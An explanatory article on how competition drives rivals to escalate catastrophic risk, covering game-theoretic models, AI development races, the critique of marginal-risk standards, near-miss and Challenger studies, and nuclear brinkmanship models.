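# How competition escalates catastrophic risk-taking

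## What does it mean for rivals to outbid one another in risk?

Rivals outbid one another in risk when each responds to the others' risk-taking by accepting as much risk or more, to avoid losing ground. This matters most when the danger is a catastrophe, meaning an event bad enough to end or cripple the whole contest and harm bystanders as well as rivals. Competitors can then end up taking more catastrophic risk than any of them would have chosen alone. Economists and nuclear strategists have studied versions of this since the Cold War, and a growing body of recent work applies the same ideas to companies and states developing artificial intelligence (AI).

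In a hypothetical example of this escalation, two companies, A and B, are developing the same powerful and poorly understood technology. Each tests every new version for twelve weeks, asks outside experts to review it, and keeps it on an isolated network until the review is over. An undetected fault could do enormous damage far beyond the two companies. A cuts its tests to eight weeks and reaches customers a month early. B starts losing sales and cuts its own tests to eight weeks. A then drops the outside review, and B drops it too. B connects its next version to the open internet while testing is still under way, and A does the same a few weeks later. After these six moves, the gap between the companies is about the same as it was at the start, but each has weakened or dropped three protections. Both might well have refused to make all three changes at once.

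Professional ice hockey provides a milder example. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with the 1969 head injury of Boston player Teddy Green and *Newsweek*'s report on why players still played without helmets. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey, shaken by the injury, vowed to start wearing one, but Schelling noted that he did not, as anyone who watched Boston's games on television knew.

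The economist Robert H. Frank, in a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, described how this happens when players can choose whether to wear helmets. Taking off his helmet may help a player see and hear a little better, which raises his team's odds of winning, so he does it if he values those odds above his safety. Other players then do the same, which restores the original competitive balance but leaves every player at greater risk.

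### Three conditions

The hockey case clearly shows one feature of the pattern, that the reward depends on relative position. Playing without a helmet gives a player an advantage only while opponents wear theirs, and the month that company A saved likewise helps only while its rivals don't save the same time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize, where each lab's chance of winning depends on how early it arrives compared with the others. A lab that slows down alone lowers its odds, but the odds don't change if all the labs slow down together.

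Competition can favor the more careful rival when buyers can judge safety and will pay for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can change the outcome. Rivals therefore outbid one another in risk only when being less careful can put them ahead and the prize goes to whoever is ahead.

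A further condition for rivals to escalate toward catastrophe is that much of the loss falls on other people, or on all the rivals alike. Hockey doesn't meet this condition, because a player who leaves off his helmet risks mainly his own skull. Economists call an effect of one party's choice on another party an externality. An external loss is the part of a disaster's harm that falls on people other than the one who took the risk. A shared loss is harm that falls on all the rivals, whoever caused it. Most of the catastrophes in this literature cause both.

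Gan uses the term "hazard externality": each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so the risk looks smaller to the lab than it is. With three identical labs, each counts a third of the harm it does to the group. None of them counts the harm to people outside the group, and this would be true even if the labs coordinated perfectly with one another. A pact among rivals can therefore address their shared loss and still leave the public exposed to a risk it never agreed to.

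*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most or all cognitive work. The model centers on a disaster that would destroy the winner and loser alike, whereas in a textbook externality the harm falls on a third party, as when a factory pollutes a river that it does not use. Holding back therefore does not protect a cautious rival from the other side's accident.

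The remaining condition is that rivals can raise the risk they accept in small steps, such as a shorter test, a weaker safeguard or a higher alert level. If the only options had been full caution and none, the companies in the example would have had to consider the entire danger before choosing. With small steps, they compare each level of risk only with the one before it, so each increase looks small even though the increases add up. Formal models often leave this out. Schelling's paper deals only with either-or choices, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives two countries a single choice between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk. In practice, rivals make many such choices, each starting from the level of risk the last one reached.

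### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe what keeps rivals taking greater risks. Its basic concept is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

Three standard games cover most of what follows. In each, two sides choose whether to hold back or press on, and the numbers are one side's payoffs.

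| Game | Both hold back | It presses on, rival holds back | It holds back, rival presses on | Both press on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Coordination game | 0 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1000 |

The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game come from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. In its prisoner's dilemma, two sides each choose whether to build a new weapon. A side loses 1 point by building, but if it alone has the weapon, it can take 2 points from the other. Each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, building leaves it with 1 instead of 0, and if the rival builds, −1 instead of −2. So both build and end at −1, although both would have preferred 0. Schelling describes the structure as one in which each side prefers to make the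 opposite of the choice it wants the other to make, and the harm they do each other outweighs what each gains for itself.

In the kind of coordination game often called a "stag hunt", each side wants to hold back if the other does and to press on if the other does. The post's example is a nuclear first strike between two countries that can both retaliate. Striking a peaceful opponent brings retaliation and a payoff of −2, which is worse than the 0 each side gets if neither strikes. If the opponent is going to strike anyway, striking too blunts the blow and yields −4 instead of −5. The game therefore has two equilibria, one peaceful and one ruinous. Doubt about each other keeps the sides out of the peaceful one, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the obstacle to peace is temptation.

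Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, because driving on wins if the other swerves, but swerving is far better than crashing if he doesn't. Each therefore gains by convincing the other that he won't swerve.

The risk of a disaster can turn a rivalry from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose, in the weapon-building example, that building also risks an accident that would hit both sides, with an expected loss (probability times damage) of 2 for each, whether one side builds or both do. A lone builder now gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 of mutual restraint, so a side that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But if the rival builds, both sides face the accident risk anyway. Building then yields −3 and abstaining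 −4, so building is better by 1, just as it was without the accident risk. If the expected loss were only 0.5, a lone builder would still do better than under mutual restraint, and the dilemma would remain.

That arithmetic is a small version of the post's argument about AI, in which the probability of disaster and its severity relative to the prize determine which game the rivals are playing. The arithmetic assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Any added danger would weaken the incentive to follow the first builder, and enough of it would remove that incentive entirely.

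When there are more than two rivals, the benefit of restraint also depends on how many of them hold back. Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all restraining themselves than they would if nobody did, even if everyone outside the group shows no restraint. In his example of whaling, if enough ships hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the remaining whalers, however many of them join in. Catastrophic risk can be an even harder case, because *k* may be close to the total number of rivals when any one of them could cause the disaster.

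### Risk over time

The games above treat the danger as a single number. In a real escalation, the danger continues over time, and it is usually measured by the hazard rate, the probability of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, sustained for a year, gives a probability of disaster of about 11 percent.

It also matters whether the danger lies in the move or in the new position. Transition risk is risk that an actor runs once, in taking a step. State risk continues for as long as the actor stays where the step has put it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and illustrates state risk with asteroids: the longer humanity goes without a means of deflecting them, the likelier a collision becomes. For a transition risk, the time spent on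 the move does not in general settle how dangerous it is. (Some authors say "step risk" for the same thing.)

Models of AI races differ on where the risk comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that it comes entirely from developing the technology and not from using it, so firms that stop are safe from then on and keep earning from what they have already built. Gan's model includes both transition risk, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and state risk, which comes from having a system of a given strength in use. A pause ends the transition risk at once, but the state risk continues and shrinks only as safety research progresses.

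If the danger comes from releasing each new version, the two companies in the example can be safe by agreeing to stop where they are. But if it comes from running weakly guarded systems on the open internet, that agreement only keeps the hazard rate at its new, higher level, and at least one company has to reverse course to lower it.

### Races and brinkmanship

Rivals can have two quite different motives for taking greater risks. In a race, the competitors want speed or strength, and the risk is a by-product. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first with a new military or political technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer but weaker version now, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Abraham and colleagues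 describe the resulting feedback, in which each actor's decision to accelerate puts pressure on the others to do the same.

In brinkmanship, one side bids by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other will give way first. Schelling also wrote the classic account of this tactic. Brinkmanship resembles the game of chicken, except that the drivers in the simple game either crash or don't, while a government in a crisis can raise the chance of war a little, wait for a response, and raise it again.

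One way to tell racing from brinkmanship is to ask how each competitor would respond to a free and perfect safety device. A racer would install it immediately, but a government practicing brinkmanship would lose its leverage by doing so, because that leverage comes from the danger. A racer may also prefer to hide that it has dropped a safeguard, whereas a threat works only if the opponent notices it. In practice, the motives can mix. A state that puts its missiles on higher alert may want to be able to fire quickly, to frighten its opponent, or both, and the opponent may have no good way of knowing which.

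### Neighboring ideas

In plenty of wasteful competition, rivals don't outbid one another in risk. They may spend huge sums, but they don't raise the odds of a catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues point out that in much of the economic work on patent races, the loss to society is the money that the losing firms spent on research. Similarly, in the weapon-building game without the accident, both sides paid for arsenals that canceled out.

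Outbidding also requires that a rival's conduct be part of the reason for taking the risk, so a single reckless gamble does not count. A company that skips a safety test to save money, and would have skipped it even without competitors, is careless or greedy, and better management or an ordinary fine might fix the problem.

Rivals can escalate risks knowingly as well as out of ignorance. In 1942, as Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry lasted until the first bomb test in 1945. The scientists judged the danger small and went ahead with a project driven partly by fear of a German bomb. Ignorance can still add to the risk, particularly when the safeguard a rival drops is the test that would have revealed the fault.

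Political scientists who study ethnic parties and armed groups use "outbidding" in a different sense, to mean competing for supporters' loyalty through extremism. Parties take harder positions to win over voters from their own community, or militant groups escalate their violence to draw recruits and sympathy away from competitors. This theory does not depend on any shared disaster.

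## How do small risks add up, and why does each step look cheap?

Suppose two rivals compete by taking risky steps, each with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster. A step puts the rival who takes it 1 unit ahead. In a disaster, that rival would lose 100 units, and the world as a whole, including both rivals, would lose 10,000.

The first rival to take a step gains 1 unit and faces an expected loss of 0.5 percent of 100, or 0.5 units, so the step looks worthwhile and the rival takes it. The expected loss to the world is 50 units. The other rival, now 1 unit behind, can catch up by taking its own step, which adds another expected loss of 0.5 units. The two are then level again, but each has borne the risk of both steps, an expected loss of about 1 unit, and neither has gained an advantage.

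The rivals must survive all 100 such steps to avoid disaster. The probability of that is 0.995 to the 100th power, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of disaster. (Adding up 100 risks of 0.5 percent would give 50 percent, which is too high because the rivals take no more steps after a disaster.) At the start, each rival's expected loss over the 100 steps is 39 units and the world's is more than 3,900, and neither rival is ahead at the end.

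Neither rival has to miscalculate for this to happen. At the hundredth step, no choice can change the previous 99, so each rival weighs the same danger of 0.5 against the same gain of 1. Seeing the other side's move coming doesn't help much either, because each step is a small prisoner's dilemma in which stepping is better whatever the other side does. If the other side steps, a rival that holds back is one unit behind and still exposed to the danger, for a total of −1.5, while matching the step brings the total to −1. If the other side holds back, stepping is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.

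The 39 percent figure applies if the danger is transition risk, which passes once the step is over. State risk lasts after the step, so it accumulates much faster. If each step permanently adds 0.5 percentage points to the monthly hazard rate, and the rivals together take one step a month, the chance of disaster after 20 months is about 66 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the same 20 steps carried only transition risk.

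### The test for a single step

An actor that considers only its own interests accepts a step when the probability of disaster the step adds (*p*), multiplied by the actor's own loss if disaster comes (*L*), is less than the actor's gain (*b*). The highest risk it will accept is *b*/*L*, which in the example is 1/100, or 1 percent.

A decision-maker who bore everyone's losses could use the same rule, but the loss would be 10,000 instead of 100, and the gain would be the step's total value to everyone. A lead over a rival adds nothing to that total, because one side gains what the other loses. Even if the step also produced something of real value, such as a better medicine worth 1 unit, the highest acceptable risk would be 1/10,000, or 0.01 percent. The rivals will therefore take any step with a risk between 0.01 and 1 percent, although the world would be better off without it.

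If the two rivals merged or agreed to act as one, they would take into account 200 of the 10,000 units at stake. They would stop taking steps that only cancel each other out. But they would still accept a 0.5 percent risk for a joint profit of 2 units, because their own expected loss is 1 unit. Everyone else would bear an expected loss of 49 units.

### How much risk would a single decision-maker accept?

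A decision-maker who bears all the losses may still accept some risks. Suppose the first step in the example would bring the world benefits worth 80 units, the second 60 and the third 40. Each step has an expected loss of about 50 units, so this decision-maker would take the first two and stop. Rivals who apply the private test would continue. Only the risk they take beyond the second step counts as escalation.

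In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates such a benchmark for AI. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries some risk of human extinction each year it runs. To compare the two, he uses the value that people place on their own lives. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gained, so running AI for another year is worthwhile. At 2 percent a year, the loss is 12 percent, and the best choice is to shut AI down immediately.

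Even in the 1 percent case, stopping eventually becomes the better choice, because people who grow richer have more to lose by dying. Jones would stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that well-being has a ceiling. Jones also considers an AI that poses all its risk at the moment people adopt it.

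| γ | Total extinction risk accepted at 1% a year | Accepted at 2% a year | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | Same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 33% | 0 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 2% | 0 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones's decision-maker runs AI for 40 years if γ is 1, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold, but for only four and a half years if γ is 2. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because they directly offset the danger of death, whereas extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling.

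These results are too sensitive to the assumed risk to set a limit on anyone's conduct. Jones made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent for illustration, and the best policy changes from four decades of AI at 1 percent to none at 2 percent. The calculation also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which Jones acknowledges many people would dispute. It leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. Still, it gives a reason to expect the benchmark to be above zero in some cases and zero in others.

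In Jones's models, giving up AI removes the risk that comes with it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the case where existing technology is dangerous too. If it carries a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 percent, and over longer periods the chance falls toward zero. Survival over the very long run requires the hazard rate itself to fall toward zero.

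Moving faster may then be safer. If humanity must pass through a period with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of disaster is 39 percent if the period lasts 100 years and 22 percent if it lasts 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a richer society will sacrifice more consumption for safety, so the hazard rate could first rise with technology and then fall. They conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

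Speed offers no such protection when the steps themselves are dangerous. One hundred steps with a 0.5 percent risk each carry the same total risk whether they take a decade or a century. Speed can also be disastrous if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard rate equals the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time and the growing divisor represents steadily improving safety. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, safety improves too slowly to offset it and catastrophe is certain.

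The more optimistic results also depend on someone choosing safety policy for everyone. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology, however rich people are. This objection is strong where rivals set their own safeguards, because growing richer makes each rival value survival more without making it take the other's losses into account.

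### Marginal risk

A company can justify a step by pointing to its marginal risk, which is the risk the step adds compared with a stated baseline, such as what competitors already do. The AI researcher David Krueger criticizes this reasoning in the 2026 post *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a biology lab so insecure that it has a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic every month. The first lab's conduct would not become acceptable if another lab turned out to be equally careless.

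Krueger's more practical objection is that developers can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller, more frequent steps. If a safety rule allows only steps that add no more than a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the 0.5 percent step in the example would fail. Five steps of 0.1 percent in the same amount of time would all pass and add up to almost exactly the same risk, and 500 of them would again bring the chance of disaster to 39 percent. Some AI companies' rules use competitors' conduct as the baseline, which can also rise with every step those competitors take.

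Road safety presents the same puzzle. The risk of dying on a one-mile drive is so small that a driver might ignore it, but as *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* points out, a 500-mile trip is made up of 500 one-mile drives. A driver who judges each mile separately could decide 500 times that a seat belt isn't worth the trouble, even if they would want one for the whole trip.

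Five small steps are safer than one large one if people use the time between them to look for trouble and turn back when they find it. Krueger's argument applies to steps taken at the same overall pace, with no added checking. A limit on how much risk a developer may add per month would close the loophole, but Krueger had not seen anyone propose one.

Such a limit would also have to cover all developers together. Krueger notes that if ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by 10 percent. In the running example, two rivals who each take one step a month reach 100 steps in 50 months, while ten rivals get there in 10.

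A commenter replied that an extra developer may add much less risk than this suggests. In the commenter's scenario, each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and a 10 percent chance of making it safe by then. The first to build one determines the outcome for the world. The first developer adds most of the danger, creating a 72 percent chance of doom alone. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 percent, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe, so the chance of doom is 86.4 percent. A third developer raises it to only 89.28 percent.

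Krueger conceded that the original calculation was too simple and added a footnote, but replied that it is more accurate when the risks are small. Changing the commenter's 80 percent to 8 percent supports his point. One developer then creates a 7.2 percent chance of doom, two create 13.8 percent and three create 19.9 percent, so the third adds nearly a third of the total. The commenter had also agreed that such calculations ignore the chance of coordination, which becomes harder with more parties.

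Another commenter objected that people at AI companies defend their work because they believe it improves the odds of a good outcome, not because they think it adds little risk. If a careful developer does displace a careless one, its marginal risk is negative, and many such steps add up to less risk overall. Krueger answered that the criticism was aimed at the use of marginal risk as an official standard, not at any particular person's reasons.

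The risks from different developers may also be correlated, as noted in the footnote. If all of them build on similar technology, they may all be safe or all be in danger for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the technology is harmless and a 10 percent chance that every step carries a 5 percent risk. The first step then has a 0.5 percent risk, as in the running example. But after 100 steps the chance of disaster is only about 10 percent, compared with 39 percent if the risks were independent, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of the steps carries any risk.

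### What a safe record can teach

When the risks of different steps are correlated, surviving some steps is also evidence about the danger of the rest. In the example just given, 20 safe steps would lower the probability that the technology is dangerous from 10 percent to just under 4 percent. An actor who has taken many steps without harm therefore has some reason to feel safer, but often less than it seems.

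Suppose an actor has taken 20 steps without a disaster and knows only that each carried the same risk. If that risk was 13.9 percent, the chance of surviving all 20 was 5 percent, so by the usual 95 percent standard the actor can't rule out a risk of nearly 14 percent per step. Ruling out a risk of even 0.5 percent would take 598 safe steps in a row. If the risk really is 0.5 percent, the chance of getting that far without a disaster is about 5 percent.

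A record of safe steps is even less informative if the steps get more dangerous. If the risk rises by an equal amount each time, 20 safe steps are compatible with a 27 percent risk on the next one, by the same standard. Rising risk is the more realistic assumption for rivals who drop their least important safeguards first, or who build a more powerful system each time.

People can become too comfortable even with a risk they know about. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) studies near misses, events in which chance helped prevent a failure. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003. Foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch, and with each successful mission NASA's engineers and managers seemed to consider the debris less dangerous.

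Dillon and Tinsley ran experiments with students and with NASA managers and contractors (*Management Insights*, 2008). Participants rated project managers whose projects had narrowly escaped failure more favorably than managers who had made the same decisions and failed, and thought the lucky managers more deserving of promotion. An organization that promotes people this way will reward some of them for taking risks that happened to turn out well.

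In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. In a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*, they and their colleague Peter Madsen described a version in which a severe sandstorm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Three-quarters of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups knew the 40 percent figure, so ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the difference.

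In the running example, a rival accepts any step it believes has a risk below 1 percent. If a run of luck leads it to estimate risks at a fifth of their true size, it will accept steps with a true risk of up to 5 percent.

Expertise does not seem to prevent the effect. In a follow-up study described in Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both risk experts and members of the public bought less flood insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate ahead of a hurricane. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that participants took fewer precautions after reading about a near miss that did no harm, but not after one with striking signs of damage. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their willingness to take risks.

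Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and behavior outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. South Carolina residents had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, but this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran.

Organizations can also fail to record their near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Madsen examined two decades of unmanned NASA flights and found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. If competition also leads a company to put less emphasis on safety, it may record fewer near misses while its risks are growing.

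### The *Challenger* launch decisions

The best-known study of how an organization gets used to danger is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Vaughan found that each time, NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol analyzed the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They came to accept as normal the damage they had once considered a departure from the design, and they judged later damage against it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

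In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's own procedures, and nobody knowingly risked the crew's lives. The decisions that look reckless in hindsight seemed routine to those who made them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, had already compared the reasoning behind them to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

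Vaughan's explanation may be too kind to the managers, because not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months before the launch, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold. The commission found that the company's management overruled them at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan replied to this kind of criticism in part by pointing out that the engineers' data were weak, since O-rings had been damaged on warm days too.

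We also can't tell from a single disaster how often normalization leads to one. Organizations accept many anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and few books are written about those cases. No competitor was matching NASA's decisions on O-rings, so an organization can evidently drift toward greater risk without a rival to outdo.

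## What happens when risk itself is the bid?

Two states that can each destroy the other, even after absorbing a first strike, still have disputes to settle. Neither can win one by threatening an all-out nuclear attack, because carrying out the threat would be suicide and the other side knows it. Schelling offered a way around this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take a step, such as a blockade or a limited war, that makes nuclear war more likely to start by accident or miscalculation. Its opponent can believe this threat because the government only has to accept some risk of disaster, not disaster itself.

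Schelling later compared the two sides to climbers at the edge of a cliff. If the edge is clearly marked and the ground is firm, neither can frighten the other by walking toward it, since neither would jump. If there are loose pebbles underfoot and gusts of wind, just standing near the edge becomes a threat. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) quotes this passage and describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The danger has to be high enough to make the opponent give way but low enough for the threatening side to bear.

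A crisis then becomes a competition in taking risks, and it can escalate even if nobody is reckless. Leaders may dread every step and still take it because backing down seems worse.

### How much risk will a side bear?

The political scientist Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes each side's position with three numbers: the value of prevailing (*w*), the cost of yielding (*s*) and the cost of disaster (*d*). Suppose a side knew that it would prevail if it ran a total risk *r*. Its expected payoff from doing so would be *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, and yielding would bring −*s*. It would therefore accept any risk for which

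*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*, or *r* ≤ (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

Powell calls the highest such risk the side's resolve, *R*. If prevailing is worth 1, yielding −1 and disaster −19, resolve is 2/20, or 10 percent. With the payoffs used earlier for the game of chicken, where a crash is worth −1,000, resolve is about 0.2 percent.

In a real crisis, nobody knows in advance how much risk it will take to win. Suppose instead that the sides take turns. On its turn, a side can quit and lose *s*, or take a step that adds a chance *f* of disaster. If both survive the step, the rival gives way with probability *q*. If the rival holds on, the first side can still quit on its next turn. Stepping is better than quitting if

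(1 − *f*)[*qw* − (1 − *q*)*s*] − *fd* > −*s*,

which simplifies to *f*/(1 − *f*) < *q* × *R*/(1 − *R*). For small risks, the largest step a side will take is roughly its resolve multiplied by the chance that its rival gives way. A side with a resolve of 10 percent that sees a one-in-four chance of the rival giving way will accept a step of up to 2.7 percent. (If the rival may answer with a dangerous step of its own, the limit is a little lower.)

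As in the earlier example of 100 small steps, a side deciding whether to take another step doesn't count the risk it has already survived. If the chance of the rival giving way stays at one in four, the side will take ten steps in a row that each carry a 2 percent risk. Their combined risk is 18 percent, more than the side would have accepted at the start even for certain victory. The climb normally stops because *q* changes. A rival looks tougher each time it holds on, until one side decides that the other probably won't give way.

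Powell's own model is simpler in one respect, because each side decides only how long to hold on while the danger grows. If both know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side would eventually lose and so yields before running any risk. The risk of disaster is greatest when the two sides are most uncertain about who is more resolute.

In Powell's examples, states run risks well below their resolve. If each state sees a 50 percent chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, a state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of about 1.5 percent. Holding on longer would improve its chances of winning, but not by enough to justify the added danger. Powell chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't measure how dangerous real crises are.

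In this model, protection can backfire. A missile defense that halved the expected harm from disaster in the example above, from 19 to 9.5, would raise resolve from 10 to 19 percent, and the protected state would run greater risks. In Powell's calculations for a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state, moderately effective defenses raise the probability that a nuclear weapon hits the United States, and only very effective ones lower it.

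Slowing the growth of the danger may not help either. In *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, Nalebuff (1986) found that the total risk two sides run in equilibrium does not depend on how fast the danger rises, because they hold out longer when it rises more slowly.

### Why the more resolute side can lose

Powell's 1988 article *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* models brinkmanship between two states that are each unsure of the other's resolve. In this model, the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail.

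The rule for a single step suggests one way this could happen. A state with a resolve of 10 percent that sees only a 10 percent chance of its rival giving way will accept a step that carries at most about a 1.1 percent risk. Its rival has a resolve of only 5 percent but sees an even chance of the first state giving way, so it will accept up to 2.6 percent. If the next step carries a 2 percent risk, the more resolute state quits and the less resolute one goes ahead. In Powell's 2003 model, too, a state can push harder if its opponent believes it is tough.

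The 1988 article also finds that correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable. A state that wrongly believes its rival is far more determined would yield at once, but if it learns that the two are about equally determined, it has a reason to resist. Better information reduces the danger when it makes clear who would win, but can increase it when it reveals that the contest is close.

### When armies add to the danger

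These formulas don't include military force. In many crises, though, a larger force improves a side's chances on the battlefield and also makes nuclear war more likely. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds this trade-off to the model. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, highly violent conflicts become less likely and less violent ones more likely, a pattern strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

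Some challengers may be able to ease the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a limited conventional option, meaning an operation that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the state wants to avoid.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) questions the assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. The longer a conventional war lasts, the more chances there are for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the enemy's command system. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longest. A state may therefore reduce the risk by sending enough troops to end the war quickly.

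In Schram's model, a defender chooses the size of its force, and a challenger decides whether to attack. If attacked, the defender yields or fights. A war ends either conventionally or by turning nuclear. The hazard rate for nuclear war is a constant, *n*. The hazard rate for a conventional ending is α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and α sets how quickly such wars end. The chance that the war turns nuclear is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates.

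Suppose *n* is 2 percent a month and α is 0.05. If the armies are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), the conventional rate is 20 percent a month, and the chance of nuclear war is 2/22, or 9 percent. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the conventional rate rises to 56 percent a month and the chance of nuclear war falls to 3.5 percent. A weak defender that builds up its army will therefore raise the nuclear risk until the sides are equal, then lower it.

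Schram finds that greater nuclear risk makes war less common but can either raise or lower the forces a defender needs. When both sides care a lot about the prize, as with West Germany in the Cold War, the fear of nuclear war helps deter the challenger, so a smaller army is enough. When both care less, the danger makes the defender reluctant to fight, so it needs a larger army to make its resistance believable.

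The model could explain why the Soviet Union used overwhelming force against the Hungarian revolution of 1956. The Soviets sent 30,000 troops and regained control in about eight days, although their leaders thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. But their fear that the revolt would spread could also explain the decision. The model's result also depends on the danger coming mainly from how long the conflict lasts. Schram leaves open the possibility that a massive initial attack is itself more likely to set off a nuclear war.

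### The dollar auction

Powell compares brinkmanship to an unusual auction. Ordinarily only the winner pays, but in a crisis both sides run the risk, and its size depends on when the first side quits.

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) had already described an auction with a similar trap. The highest bidder gets a dollar, but the runner-up also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. Opening with 5 cents looks like a bargain, and so does topping it with 10. In an example from Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), player A has bid 95 cents and player B has bid $1. If A stops, A loses 95 cents, but if A bids $1.05 and wins, A loses only 5 cents. B then faces the same choice, and the rules set no limit on the bidding.

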